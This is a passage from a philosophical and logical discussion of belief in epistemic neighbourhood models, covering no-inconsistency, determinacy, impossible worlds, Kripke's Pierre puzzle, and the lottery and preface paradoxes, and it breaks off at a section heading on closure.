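The horse race provides an example of each kind of falsehood. "Horse 1 wins and horse 1 does not win" is false at every world, so no agent believes it, whatever she knows. "Horse 3 wins" is consistent and true at w₃, but an agent with the cell {w₁, w₂} has ruled out w₃, so its overlap with her cell is ∅ and she does not believe it.

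Someone could accept the ban on contradictions and reject the ban on known falsehoods. For example, an owner might know that horse 3 is lame and still believe, out of loyalty, that it will win. This belief is not a contradiction. A model whose lists contained whole propositions instead of overlaps could represent it by {w₃} and still keep ∅ off the list. So the ban on known falsehoods depends on the rule for belief sentences as well as on (ni). Under the loose rule, this ban depends on condition (c). Without (c), {w₃} could be a neighbourhood, and the agent would then believe that horse 3 wins.

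The stronger ban seems right for betting belief, because the owner gives horse 3 no chance, so any bet on it is a certain loss. The ban is less obviously right for belief in a wider sense, although one may doubt that the owner both knows that the horse will lose and believes that it will win.

Van Eijck and Li extend the condition to what an agent would believe on a supposition. If she supposes something that she knows to be false, no worlds in her cell remain, so the only possible neighbourhood is ∅. The condition excludes ∅, so her list of neighbourhoods is empty and she believes nothing, not even a logical truth. Van Eijck and Li call this choice "somewhat arbitrary" in effect, but they use it to define knowledge in terms of belief. An agent knows φ when she does not believe even ⊤ on the supposition that ¬φ.

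### Belief as "not ruled out"

Suppose an agent's list contains every non-empty subset of her cell:

N(w) = {X ⊆ [w] : X ≠ ∅}

This is the longest list that satisfies (c) and (ni), and it also satisfies (n), (a) and monotonicity. The agent believes φ exactly when φ is true somewhere in her cell, so

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬φ

She now believes exactly the propositions she does not know to be false. In the race, she believes of each horse both that it will win and that it will lose. More generally, she believes both a proposition and its complement unless she knows which of them is true.

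Low thresholds can produce the same list. Since ∅ has probability 0, threshold belief satisfies (ni) however low the threshold is. If the three horses have equal chances and t is 0.3, each world has probability 1/3, which is above t, so every non-empty proposition is on the list. Van Eijck and Renne find it unintuitive that an agent with a threshold below ½ can believe φ and believe ¬φ while never believing a contradiction. They suggest a connection with paraconsistent logic, in which inconsistent premises do not entail every conclusion. They also find it odd that such an agent believes φ whenever she does not believe ¬φ. This happens because if ¬φ has probability at most t, then φ has probability at least 1 − t, which is greater than t when t is below ½.

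According to Bjorndahl and Özgün, a speaker who claims to believe that Mary is in her office, but admits to being unsure, is making a "possibilistic" claim. If this means only that the speaker has not ruled out Mary's being there, it seems too weak for "believe", and "might" is a better word. Someone who has not ruled out either possibility can say that Mary might be in her office and might not be, but can't reasonably say that she believes Mary is there and also believes Mary is not.

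### Each belief and all beliefs together

Van Eijck and Li apply no-inconsistency to each belief separately, requiring that an agent "does not hold an inconsistent belief". Each of her beliefs must be true at some world in her cell, but different beliefs may be true at different worlds. Three agents in the horse race, none of whom has ruled out any of the three worlds, show how much this condition allows.

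| What the agent believes | Is each belief possible? | Can any two be true together? | Can all be true together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever she has not ruled out | yes | no | no |
| Whatever is true at two or more worlds | yes | yes | no |
| Whatever is true at w₁ | yes | yes | yes |

All three agents satisfy (ni). Determinacy rules out the agent in the top row and, given monotonicity, also implies (ni), as the next section shows. The agent in the middle row has the betting beliefs from the race with equal chances. Lotteries and prefaces are larger examples of the same kind.

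Closure under conjunction would exclude the first two agents. If an agent believes X and believes Y, and no world belongs to both, closure puts X ∩ Y = ∅ on her list, which violates (ni). Together, closure and (ni) require that any finite number of her beliefs be true together at some world. (ni) is therefore much stronger in relational models, where belief is always closed under conjunction.

### A false belief about arithmetic

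Suppose someone thinks that 1,001 is prime, although it equals 7 × 11 × 13. If the truths of arithmetic hold at every world, "1,001 is prime" is true at no world. Its truth set is ∅, so by (ni) she does not believe it in the model. Nobody in such a model believes a false arithmetical statement, although real people often do.

Giving up (ni) would not help. All false sentences of arithmetic have the same truth set, so with ∅ on her list she would also believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and that horse 1 both wins and loses. If her beliefs were monotonic she would believe everything. Speaks (2007), in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*, shows that anyone who identifies propositions with sets of worlds faces this problem. The argument, in outline, is:

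1. A necessary falsehood P entails every proposition Q, so P and P ∧ Q are true at the same worlds and are the same proposition.
2. Anyone who believes P therefore believes P ∧ Q.
3. Anyone who believes a conjunction believes its parts, so she believes Q.
4. Since Q could be any proposition, she believes everything. But nobody believes everything, so nobody believes P.

If "water is H₂O" is a necessary truth, it follows that nobody has ever believed that water is not H₂O. Speaks considers such conclusions clearly incorrect.

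A modeller can let an agent believe "1,001 is prime" without violating (ni) by treating it as a basic sentence p and choosing a valuation that makes p true at some worlds. This is formally easy, but it is hard to explain what those worlds are like. On Robert Stalnaker's view, 1,001 is composite at those worlds, as it is at every world, but the sentence "1,001 is prime" means something else there. Others hold that they are impossible worlds, where 1,001 is prime.

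### Beliefs about sentences

Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, defends a version of Stalnaker's view, on which believing that 1,001 is prime is believing that the sentence "1,001 is prime" expresses the one necessarily true proposition, W. This belief is false but not impossible, because the words could have had other meanings. If "prime" had meant "odd", for example, the sentence would have expressed W. The belief's truth set contains the worlds where the words have such meanings, so it is not empty.

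But people usually know what their words mean. If the agent knows that "prime" means prime, her cell contains no world where it means "odd". The sentence is then false throughout her cell, so by K¬φ → ¬Bφ she cannot believe that it is true. Speaks makes a similar objection using Fermat's Last Theorem. Since the theorem is a necessary truth, anyone who believes that the sentence stating it means what it does must also believe that the sentence is true, even if she has never seen a proof.

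Soysal replies that Stalnaker should not grant speakers this belief about meaning. At best, they believe that the sentence "'1,001 is prime' means that 1,001 is prime" is true, which is a belief about another sentence.

But the problem arises again even without any assumption about meaning. In Soysal's example, Ola knows that certain axioms express W, and that whatever is derivable from them does too. Each theorem is necessarily derivable, so in the model Ola also knows that it is derivable. By the closure of knowledge, Ola knows that every theorem expresses W. If "1,001 is not prime" is one of the theorems, Ola cannot believe that "1,001 is prime" is true.

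Stalnaker answers that one person can have several belief states, each for a different task or context. Soysal cites an example from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo. A person solving a crossword may be unable to think of a six-letter word that ends in "mt", but would say yes at once if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word. On this view, deduction combines separate belief states. Neighbourhood models already allow for beliefs that an agent never combines, but this does not help with Ola, who knows the axioms, because knowledge in these models is still closed under conjunction.

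Soysal accepts that belief can be fragmented in this way, but doubts that fragmentation explains every mathematical failure. Ola may write down all the axioms and rules before starting on a proof, so that they are all available for one task, and still not find the proof.

Soysal instead requires an ability to compute. To know that a mathematical sentence is true, a person needs both the information that it is true and an algorithm that, within some limit on time and effort, reliably answers "True" when she has to determine the sentence's truth-value. For belief, the algorithm need not be reliable. This explains well how Ola can know the axioms but not the theorem, but it seems less helpful with a false belief. Soysal still assumes that whatever a person believes is true at every world compatible with her belief state, so requiring an algorithm can rule out beliefs but cannot add any. Someone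 who accepts the axioms and also thinks that 1,001 is prime probably still needs two belief states.

Another objection concerns translation. An English speaker and a German speaker who both think that 1,001 is prime seem to agree about a number, but on Stalnaker's view their beliefs are about different sentences. In *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, Nuffer (2009) raises a variant of this objection, which goes back to Alonzo Church, and argues that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid it fails.

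### Impossible worlds

One can instead add worlds where impossible things are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Impossible Worlds* supports this with an "argument from ways". People who accept possible worlds often say these worlds are just the ways things could have been. There also seem to be ways things could not have been, and by the same reasoning these are impossible worlds. Hintikka (1989), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, calls it "obviously mistaken" to assume that everyone knows all the consequences of what they know, and defends the use of impossible worlds in response.

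*Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes how to add impossible worlds to a relational model. Each impossible world has a set of sentences that are true there, which need not obey any laws of logic. The worlds that the agent considers possible may include impossible ones. A sentence is still valid if it is true at all the possible worlds, so the logic of the world around her does not change. For example, "Horse 1 wins or horse 1 does not win" remains valid, even if it is false at an impossible world that she considers possible.

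The same idea works for neighbourhoods. Let the agent's cell consist of an ordinary world w and an impossible world i, where "1,001 is prime" is true, and let her list be

N(w) = {{i}, {w, i}}

She believes that 1,001 is prime. If "2 + 2 = 5" is false at i as well as at w, its truth set is ∅ and she does not believe it. So she can believe one arithmetical falsehood without believing all of them. This list satisfies (ni), but (ni) no longer guarantees ¬B⊥. If a contradiction is true at i, its truth set is {i}, and she believes it.

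The main worry about impossible worlds is that they distinguish too many propositions. Soysal reports the complaint that on standard accounts no two sentences express the same proposition. An agent could then believe that horses 1 and 2 will lose without believing that horses 2 and 1 will lose. She could also believe a conjunction without believing its parts, since the conjunction might be true at an impossible world where a part is false.

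If only impossible worlds that respect obvious inferences are admitted, they must also respect long proofs, which consist of obvious steps. Suppose that 1,001 is prime at i, that the multiplication table is correct there, and that every obvious consequence of what is true at i is also true at i. A contradiction follows in a few steps. If it is also obvious that anything follows from a contradiction, every sentence is true at i, and the agent with {i} on her list believes everything. To avoid this, one must decide which obvious inferences an impossible world may break, and there seems to be no principled way to choose them.

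Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, finds a related difficulty in an approach by Max Cresswell. When the approach is amended to avoid some unwelcome consequences, it becomes a model on which knowledge is a relation to sentences, which is a kind of model that defenders of possible worlds often criticise.

### Ideal agents

The simplest reply is that the models describe ideal agents, who never make mistakes in arithmetic. This fits van Eijck and Li's stated aim, a "core logic of rational belief". It also fits threshold belief, because a probability measure on possible worlds assigns probability zero to every false arithmetical statement. The idealisation does little harm when the models are applied to bets on horses.

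The assumption that agents are ideal fits less well with how van Eijck and Li motivate their conditions, which they do partly by appealing to what "most people" believe. In their example, Alice believes "somewhat irrationally" that her lottery ticket will win, so she is not ideal in every respect. A defender can answer that Alice is ideal only in her logic, since her belief is poorly supported but could be true.

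An agent who reasons perfectly can still believe some necessary falsehoods. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker discusses O'Leary, who thinks that Hesperus, the evening star, might not be Phosphorus, the morning star. Both are Venus, and on Stalnaker's semantic theory "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is a necessary truth. If O'Leary comes to believe that they are different, he has made no error in reasoning, because it took astronomy to discover that they are the same.

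Stalnaker begins by asking what O'Leary thinks the world might be like. In a world that fits O'Leary's view, one body appears where Venus in fact appears in the evening, and a different body appears where Venus in fact appears in the morning. Such a world is possible, so a modeller can include it in O'Leary's cell, and (ni) allows O'Leary to believe that things are that way. This leaves unexplained how O'Leary can learn from "Hesperus is Phosphorus" that things are not that way, if that sentence is true at every world.

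## Determinacy: not believing a proposition and its complement

An agent who believes whatever she has not ruled out satisfies both monotonicity and no-inconsistency. Before a coin toss, for example, she believes both that the coin will land heads and that it will land tails. Determinacy rules her out:

(d) If X ∈ N(w), then [w] − X ∉ N(w).

The corresponding axiom is D:

Bφ → ¬B¬φ

If an agent believes φ, then [w] ∩ ⟦φ⟧ is on her list. The set of worlds in her cell where φ is false is the complement of this set, so by (d) it is not on the list, and she does not believe ¬φ. When a cell has three worlds, 27 of the 128 lists that contain W satisfy (d), and 11 of these 27 are also monotonic.

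The letter D comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, where the same axiom means that whatever is obligatory is permitted. In 2014, van Eijck and Renne described the property as a form of consistency. They read ¬B¬φ as "φ is consistent with the agent's beliefs", so on their reading the axiom means that whatever she believes is consistent with her beliefs. A year later van Eijck called the axiom "determinacy" and explained it in terms of betting, where someone willing to bet on φ is not willing to bet on ¬φ. "Consistent beliefs" could also mean beliefs that can all be true together, which (d) does not guarantee. The newer name avoids this confusion but wrongly suggests that the agent has made up her mind about everything.

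### Determinacy and opinionatedness

An agent who has made up her mind about everything is opinionated. For every X within her cell, she believes X or believes its complement:

Bφ ∨ B¬φ

An agent is determinate if she never believes both a proposition and its complement, and opinionated if she always believes at least one of them. Someone with betting beliefs who is about to toss a fair coin is determinate but not opinionated, since she believes neither that it will land heads nor that it will land tails.

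Van Eijck and Li describe a less obvious case. An urn contains 30 red balls, 30 green balls and 60 balls that are yellow or blue in an unknown proportion. Someone is about to draw a ball, and Alice believes only the propositions that are true for at least three of the four colours. She believes, for example, that the ball will not be blue. But she does not believe that it will be red or green, and she does not believe that it will be yellow or blue.

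An agent can also be both determinate and opinionated. In an example from van Eijck, one person in 100 has a certain disease. A test for it misses 10% of the people who have it and wrongly gives a positive result for 20% of those who do not. Before someone from this population takes the test, the probabilities are:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Disease, positive test | 0.009 |
| Disease, negative test | 0.001 |
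| No disease, positive test | 0.198 |
| No disease, negative test | 0.792 |

The last world is more probable than the other three together, so someone with betting beliefs believes exactly the propositions that are true at that world. For any proposition X, exactly one of X and its complement contains that world.

In a relational model, an agent is determinate and opinionated only when R(w) contains exactly one world, and so she has a complete picture of how things are. Betting belief requires much less, since it is opinionated whenever no proposition has a probability of exactly ½. In the race between three horses with equal chances, the agent has a view on every proposition without believing that any particular horse will win. Of the 11 lists that satisfy all the conditions for a three-world cell, four are opinionated: the list from the race and the three that come from a single accessible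 world.

It seems right to leave opinionatedness out of a logic of belief. People often suspend judgement, and there is nothing wrong with having no view on whether a fair coin will land heads.

### How the three conditions are related

In relational models, determinacy and no-inconsistency are equivalent. For lists in general they are not, but determinacy implies no-inconsistency if the list is monotonic:

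1. Suppose that ∅ is on the list.
2. Since ∅ is a subset of [w], monotonicity puts [w] on the list.
3. But [w] is the complement of ∅, so the list violates determinacy.

Van Eijck and Li prove this for beliefs under a supposition, which adds one case. If the agent knows that the supposition is false, no worlds remain in her cell under that supposition. The empty set is then its own complement, so determinacy excludes it even without monotonicity.

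Condition (n) can also replace monotonicity in the proof. As van Eijck and Renne pointed out in 2016, (n) puts [w] on the list, so determinacy keeps its complement ∅ off the list.

They also show that under monotonicity and determinacy any two believed propositions overlap, that is, have a world in common:

1. Suppose that X and Y are on the list and have no world in common.
2. Every world in Y belongs to the cell but not to X, so Y ⊆ [w] − X.
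3. By monotonicity, [w] − X is on the list, which violates determinacy.

Conversely, if every two members of a list overlap, the list satisfies determinacy, because a proposition never overlaps with its complement. Determinacy and pairwise overlap are therefore equivalent for monotonic lists.

Without monotonicity, determinacy allows someone to believe two propositions that have no world in common, such as {w₁} and {w₂} in the earlier list {{w₁}, {w₂}, W}. Adding monotonicity rules this out, because anyone who believes that horse 2 wins must then also believe that horse 1 loses, which is the complement of "horse 1 wins".

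Any two betting beliefs also have a world in common. If X has probability 0.7 and Y has probability 0.6, the two add up to 1.3, so they must share worlds with a total probability of at least 0.3. This holds only for pairs, since three beliefs may have no world in common, as in the race.

No other dependence holds among the three conditions. Since each can hold or fail, there are eight combinations, and small lists for a cell W = {w₁, w₂, w₃} provide seven of them:

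| List | Monotonicity | No-inconsistency | Determinacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| {W} | yes | yes | yes |
| every non-empty subset of W | yes | yes | no |
| every subset of W | yes | no | no |
| {{w₁}, W} | no | yes | yes |
| {{w₁}, {w₂, w₃}, W} | no | yes | no |
| {∅} | no | no | yes |
| {∅, W} | no | no | no |

The missing combination, monotonicity and determinacy without no-inconsistency, is impossible by the proof above. Determinacy alone does not exclude impossible beliefs, as the list {∅} shows. An agent with this list believes every contradiction and nothing else, not even that one of the horses will win. Her list lacks W and so violates (n), which makes it a counterexample only for someone who drops both (n) and monotonicity.

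Van Eijck and Renne's 2014 paper lists no-inconsistency (¬B⊥) separately, even though it follows from other conditions, because determinacy (D) is optional there. They show that threshold belief satisfies ¬B⊥ at every threshold, but D only at thresholds of ½ or more, so they put ¬B⊥ in their basic logic and add D later, for the threshold ½. They also show that one can delete ¬B⊥ and the monotonicity axiom from the resulting stronger logic without losing any theorems. Van Eijck and Li name all three conditions when they motivate their models, but their formal definition includes only determinacy, which implies the other two when combined with strong commitment.

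Apart from the history of the papers, another reason to separate the two conditions is that someone may want to exclude impossible beliefs but allow violations of determinacy. An impossible belief is a fault in a single belief, whereas a violation of determinacy can consist of two beliefs that are each possible on their own.

### Both sides of a bet

Nobody can expect to profit from both sides of the same even bet. Suppose an agent stakes $1 to collect $2 if φ is true. Her expected gain is 2P(φ) − 1. For the same bet on ¬φ, it is

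2(1 − P(φ)) − 1 = 1 − 2P(φ)

If believing φ means expecting to profit from an even bet on φ, an agent cannot believe both φ and ¬φ. Her expected gains from even bets of the same size on φ and ¬φ add up to zero, so at most one is positive.

This argument assumes that her confidence fits a probability measure, but a related argument does not. If she favoured both sides of the bet, she should be willing to pay a little extra for each, say $1.01 instead of $1. She would then pay $2.02 for the two bets and collect $2 whatever happened. Writers on subjective probability call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss (or gain) a Dutch book.

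At other odds, the result depends on the threshold. If she stakes p dollars to collect q on each side, her expected gains add up to q − 2p. For a threshold of 9/10, she stakes $9 to collect $10, so betting on both sides costs $18 and returns $10. For a threshold of 2/5, she stakes $2 to collect $5, so betting on both sides costs $4 and returns $5. She would be foolish to refuse such generous odds, and the only doubtful step is describing her willingness to bet at them as belief. So the betting argument supports determinacy only for thresholds of ½ or more.

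The same boundary follows from the definition of threshold belief. Suppose t ≥ ½ and P_w(X) > t. Then the complement of X has probability below 1 − t, which is at most ½ and therefore at most t. So the agent does not believe the complement.

Van Eijck and Renne's example of a race between three horses with chances of 3 : 2 : 1 illustrates both sides of the boundary. The table gives the agent's beliefs about whether each horse will win.

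| Threshold | Horse 1 (probability ½) | Horse 2 (probability ⅓) | Horse 3 (probability ⅙) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | wins, and loses | wins, and loses | loses |
| 0.4 | wins, and loses | loses | loses |
| 0.5 | no belief | loses | loses |
| 0.7 | no belief | no belief | loses |
| 0.9 | no belief | no belief | no belief |

Threshold belief is always opinionated if the threshold t is below ½ and always determinate if t is at least ½, but neither range guarantees both properties. A threshold below ½ violates determinacy only if some proposition has a probability strictly between t and 1 − t. If a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.9, an agent with a threshold of 0.3 believes that it will land heads and does not believe that it will land tails.

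### Kripke's Pierre

Saul Kripke's *A Puzzle about Belief* (1979) contains a well-known case of someone who seems to violate determinacy without being irrational. Pierre grows up in France and, from what he learns there about London, sincerely says "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a shabby part of London, learns English from the people around him, and comes to accept "London is not pretty" without taking back the French sentence. In *Puzzling Pierre*, David Lewis's reply to Kripke, Pierre takes it for granted that the ugly city where he lives is not the enchanting one he heard about in France.

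Ted Sider's handout *Kripke's puzzle about belief* sets out the principles that turn this story into a puzzle. By the disquotation principle, someone who sincerely assents to a sentence believes what it expresses. By the translation principle, if a sentence expresses a truth in one language, its translations express truths in theirs. Now:

1. Pierre assents to "Londres est jolie". By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
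2. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
3. Pierre assents to "London is not pretty". By disquotation in English, he believes that London is not pretty.

If "London" and "Londres" stand for the same city at every world, Pierre believes a proposition and its complement. It is hard to reject step 3 by denying that he understands the name "London". He speaks English and knows the area as well as his neighbours do, and nobody doubts that they use "London" to refer to London.

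A stronger disquotation principle adds that someone who does not assent to a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Pierre does not assent to "London is pretty", so by this principle he does not believe that London is pretty. This contradicts step 2, and the contradiction is now in our description of Pierre, not in his beliefs. Giving up determinacy would therefore help only with the weaker version of the puzzle.

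According to *Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation*, one popular response is that people sometimes hold contradictory beliefs. Determinacy would then be false of Pierre. It would also be a poor test of his rationality, because he could not discover his mistake by thinking harder.

A modeller can avoid this result by choosing worlds that reflect how things look to Pierre. Three are enough:

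- At a, the city he heard about is the city he lives in, and it is pretty.
- At b, the city he heard about is the city he lives in, and it is ugly.
- At c, they are two cities. The one he heard about is pretty and the one he lives in is ugly.

"The city I heard about is pretty" is the proposition {a, c}, and "the city I live in is ugly" is {b, c}. They overlap at c, so he can believe both, and even their conjunction, without violating determinacy. If he learns that there is only one city, c drops out of his cell. This leaves {a} and {b}, which are complements, so determinacy now requires him to give up at least one of the two beliefs, as he surely should. This solution doesn't yet explain why the reports in steps 2 and 3 sound true, since neither {a, c} nor {b, c} is simply the proposition that London is pretty or that it is not.

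*Pierre and circumspection in belief-formation* defends a different response. When Pierre discovers his mistake, he will, if he is wise, blame himself for having jumped to conclusions. His evidence was as strong as that of his Parisian friends and his London neighbours, so they should have been more careful too. On this view he should have believed neither proposition, which determinacy allows. But a standard of evidence too strict for Pierre's neighbours to hold a view about their own city would leave most people with few beliefs. Pierre's case seems to be a problem less for determinacy than for the assumption that a sentence containing a name always contributes the same set of worlds to a person's beliefs.

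### Divided minds

A person can hold contradictory beliefs without being mistaken about names. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, give the example of a politician who in one frame of mind believes that a balanced budget is important, and in another that spending must increase greatly. They also mention physicists who work with both quantum theory and general relativity, although they suspect that the two are incompatible.

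*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern 1985) proposed a logic of "local reasoning" for such people. It treats an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own cluster of beliefs. In the version in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, a function C assigns each world w a non-empty collection of sets of worlds. Each set T in C(w) contains the worlds the agent considers possible in one frame of mind. By the loose rule, the agent believes φ at w when φ is true throughout at least one of these sets.

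Consider a tipster who is sure that horse 1 will win whenever he studies the form guide, and sure that horse 2 will win whenever he listens to gossip from the stables:

C(w) = {{w₁}, {w₂}}

With the form guide in front of him, he believes that horse 1 will win. In his other frame of mind he believes that it will lose, because it loses at w₂. But he has no frame of mind in which he believes that it will both win and lose. Fagin and colleagues emphasise that someone who has received contradictory information may well believe φ and believe ¬φ, but that it is harder to imagine anyone believing φ ∧ ¬φ. To exclude belief in φ ∧ ¬φ, they suggest requiring every T to be non-empty. This requirement amounts to no-inconsistency and leaves determinacy optional.

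Adding every superset of each T gives an equivalent monotonic list, as with any list read by the loose rule. The result about overlap therefore applies, and the agent satisfies determinacy exactly when every two frames of mind have a world in common. The tipster's two frames have no world in common, so he does not satisfy determinacy. In Fagin and Halpern, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, an agent also has implicit beliefs, which come from pooling the information in all the frames of mind. Pooling the tipster's two frames leaves no world, so his implicit beliefs include contradictions.

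Some agents of this kind are "narrow-minded", meaning that in each frame of mind they refuse to admit they are ever in another. Such an agent believes that he never believes both φ and ¬φ, even when he does.

We can defend determinacy by applying it to each frame of mind separately. Models of local reasoning satisfy this version without any further condition, because a non-empty set T cannot be a subset of both a proposition and its complement. The same defence works for Jovićević's account of belief as an answer to a question. Relative to one question, the agent with the urn believes that the marble is blue, and relative to another she believes that it is not blue, but she never believes both relative to the same question.

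This defence is plausible as a description of divided minds, but it does not protect the agent from a Dutch book. Suppose the tipster reads the form guide in the morning and stakes $6 to collect $10 if horse 1 wins. In the afternoon, after hearing some gossip, he stakes another $6 to collect $10 if horse 1 loses. He has paid $12 and will collect $10 whether the horse wins or loses. Each bet looked good to him when he made it, but he bears the $2 loss whichever frame of mind he is in.

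It therefore seems better to treat determinacy as a norm for the whole agent. People seem to recognise this norm. Fagin and colleagues observe that people dislike inconsistencies and tend to revise their beliefs when they notice one. They express this as an axiom: if an agent believes both φ and ¬φ and is aware of it, then at the next moment she no longer believes both.

In an epistemic neighbourhood model, an agent with contradictory beliefs would always notice the contradiction. By condition (a), she would know that she believes φ and know that she believes ¬φ, and since knowledge is closed under conjunction, she would know that she believes both. She could not be excused, as people with contradictory beliefs usually are, on the grounds that she had never considered the two together. So determinacy is only a small further requirement on agents who already know their own beliefs. To model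 someone who has not noticed a contradiction in her beliefs, one must give up (a) as well as (d).

The norm is also easy to comply with, because it never requires a new belief. A tipster who notices the conflict can give up either opinion about horse 1, or both. Pierre is in a worse position, because he cannot discover the conflict by reflection alone. He first has to learn that London and Londres are the same city.

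## Why closure under conjunction is left out

Monotonicity and determinacy together guarantee that any two of an agent's beliefs are true together at some world in her knowledge cell. They guarantee nothing about three beliefs. Closure under conjunction would extend the guarantee to any finite number:

If X ∈ N(w) and Y ∈ N(w), then X ∩ Y ∈ N(w).

Closure under conjunction is the axiom (Bφ ∧ Bψ) → B(φ ∧ ψ). It holds in every relational model, and van Eijck and his co-authors turned to neighbourhoods largely to avoid it. The case against the axiom rests on two puzzles from the 1960s, the lottery paradox and the preface paradox.

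### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery paradox in 1961. One version involves a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, and an agent who believes every proposition to which she gives a probability above 0.99.

1. "Ticket 1 will lose" has a probability of 0.999, so she believes it.
2. The same goes for every other ticket, which gives her 1,000 beliefs of this kind.
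3. If her beliefs are closed under conjunction, she believes that all 1,000 tickets will lose.
4. She knows that one ticket will win, and she believes what she knows.
5. By closure again, she believes that every ticket will lose and one will win. This is a contradiction, so she violates no-inconsistency.

Van Eijck lists three ways out of the lottery puzzle: deny that the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, reject closure under conjunction, or deny that the agent believes there will be a winner. Van Eijck dismisses the third because hardly anyone would accept such a notion of belief. The first keeps closure but greatly restricts what counts as a belief. Williamson's Lottie is an example, since she forms no belief about whether her ticket will lose. Van Eijck rejects closure, as do Kyburg and Richard Jeffrey.

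The race between three horses with equal chances is a lottery with three tickets. The agent with betting beliefs meets all three conditions, although her beliefs that each horse will lose cannot all be true. Her list includes W, the only proposition weaker than a two-world proposition. It does not include the empty set or any single world, and the complement of a two-world proposition is a single world.

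The lottery paradox requires someone to believe that some ticket will win and also to believe of each ticket that it will lose. In a footnote, van Eijck and Renne describe it with a weaker assumption, as believing that some ticket will win without believing of any particular ticket that it will. That combination is not puzzling, and relational models allow it too. For example, someone about to toss a coin believes that it will land heads or tails without believing either one.

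### The preface paradox

David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. An author has written a history book that makes 300 claims.

1. She has checked each claim carefully and believes it.
2. Readers found mistakes in all her earlier books, so she also believes that at least one of the 300 claims is false, and says so in the preface.
3. If her beliefs are closed under conjunction, she believes that all 300 claims are true.
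4. By closure again, she believes that all the claims are true and at least one is false.

Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, and she can see this. Still, each seems reasonable, and the belief she states in the preface is a sign of good sense.

This puzzle is not stated in terms of probability, so one cannot solve it just by denying that high probability is enough for belief. The first way out of the lottery paradox is also much less attractive here. We lose little by suspending judgement about a lottery ticket, but an author who suspended judgement about each of her claims would not believe anything in her own book.

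Probability helps explain the case. Suppose the claims are independent and she gives each a probability of 0.99. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the probability of at least one mistake is about 95%. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes every claim and also the preface. More generally, Van Eijck and Renne point out that it need not be paradoxical for a conjunction to be less probable than its parts. If two propositions are independent, the probability of their conjunction is the product of their probabilities, which is lower than either unless one of them is certain or impossible.

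In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) concludes from these paradoxes that conjunction is unreliable in uncertain inference, whether or not the inference involves probabilities, and that it can be rational to have inconsistent beliefs.

### What closure would add

Suppose that an agent's cell is finite and that her list satisfies monotonicity, no-inconsistency, condition (n) and closure under conjunction.

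1. Let C be the intersection of all the propositions on her list. There are finitely many, so repeated use of closure puts C itself on the list.
2. By no-inconsistency, C is not empty.
3. By monotonicity, every proposition in the cell that C entails is on the list.
4. Every proposition on the list contains C, by the definition of C.

So her list consists of C and everything weaker:

N(w) = {X ⊆ [w] : C ⊆ X}

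If the worlds compatible with her beliefs are the worlds in C at every world of the cell, then her belief is ordinary KD45 belief. The axiom D holds because C is not empty. The two introspection axioms hold because C lies inside the cell, so the same worlds are accessible from each world in C.

Closure also makes determinacy and no-inconsistency equivalent. Determinacy already implies no-inconsistency when belief is monotonic. With closure, the converse holds too, because an agent who believes a proposition and its complement also believes their intersection, ∅.

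Adding the missing conjunctions to the race agent's list would make her believe all eight propositions. The intersections of the two-world propositions are {w₁}, {w₂} and {w₃}, and the intersection of any two of these is ∅. To satisfy both closure and no-inconsistency, she has to give up beliefs rather than add them.

Step 1 can fail in an infinite cell. Suppose a lottery has infinitely many tickets and an agent believes exactly the propositions that are false at only finitely many worlds. Her beliefs satisfy the three conditions and closure under conjunction. She believes of each ticket that it will lose, and she believes every finite conjunction of these propositions. But no world is compatible with all of them, so C is empty and is not on her list. Closure under finite conjunctions therefore does not prevent every kind of lottery paradox.

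### How many beliefs can be true together

A series of requirements lies between the three conditions and full closure. For each n, one can require that any n of the agent's beliefs are true together at some world in her cell. For n = 1 this is no-inconsistency, and for n = 2 it is equivalent to determinacy, given monotonicity. Closure and no-inconsistency together guarantee the requirement for every n.

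A threshold gives the guarantee up to some number. If t is at least (n − 1)/n, any n threshold beliefs are jointly consistent:

1. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be believed. Each has a probability above t, so each complement has a probability below 1 − t, which is at most 1/n.
2. The probabilities of the n complements therefore add up to less than 1.
3. The probability that at least one complement is true is no greater than this sum, so it is also below 1.
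4. Some world in the cell therefore lies in none of the complements. At that world, X₁, …, Xₙ are all true.

For n = 2 the required threshold is ½, and for n = 3 it is ⅔. In the race with equal chances and a threshold of ½, the complements of the three beliefs each have probability ⅓. These probabilities add up to 1, and the complements together cover the cell.

Any probability threshold t below 1 allows an agent's beliefs to be jointly inconsistent. In a fair lottery with n tickets, each ticket has a probability of (n − 1)/n of losing. If n is greater than 1/(1 − t), this probability exceeds t, so the agent believes of every ticket that it will lose, although one must win.

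| Threshold | How many beliefs are always jointly consistent | Smallest fair lottery that makes her beliefs inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | any 2 | 3 tickets |
| ⅔ | any 3 | 4 tickets |
| 0.9 | any 10 | 11 tickets |
| 0.99 | any 100 | 101 tickets |
| 0.999 | any 1,000 | 1,001 tickets |

Joint consistency is weaker than closure, because an agent may fail to believe a conjunction that is possible. Van Eijck and Renne show that closure can fail at any threshold with only three horses. In their example, horse 2 has a chance of exactly t of winning, and the other two split the rest equally. With t = 0.9, the chances are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. "Horse 1 loses" and "horse 3 loses" each have a probability of 0.95, so the agent believes both. Their conjunction, "horse 2 wins", has a probability of 0.9, which is not above the threshold, so she does not believe it. Her beliefs are still jointly consistent,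 since they are all true if horse 2 wins.

### The case for closure

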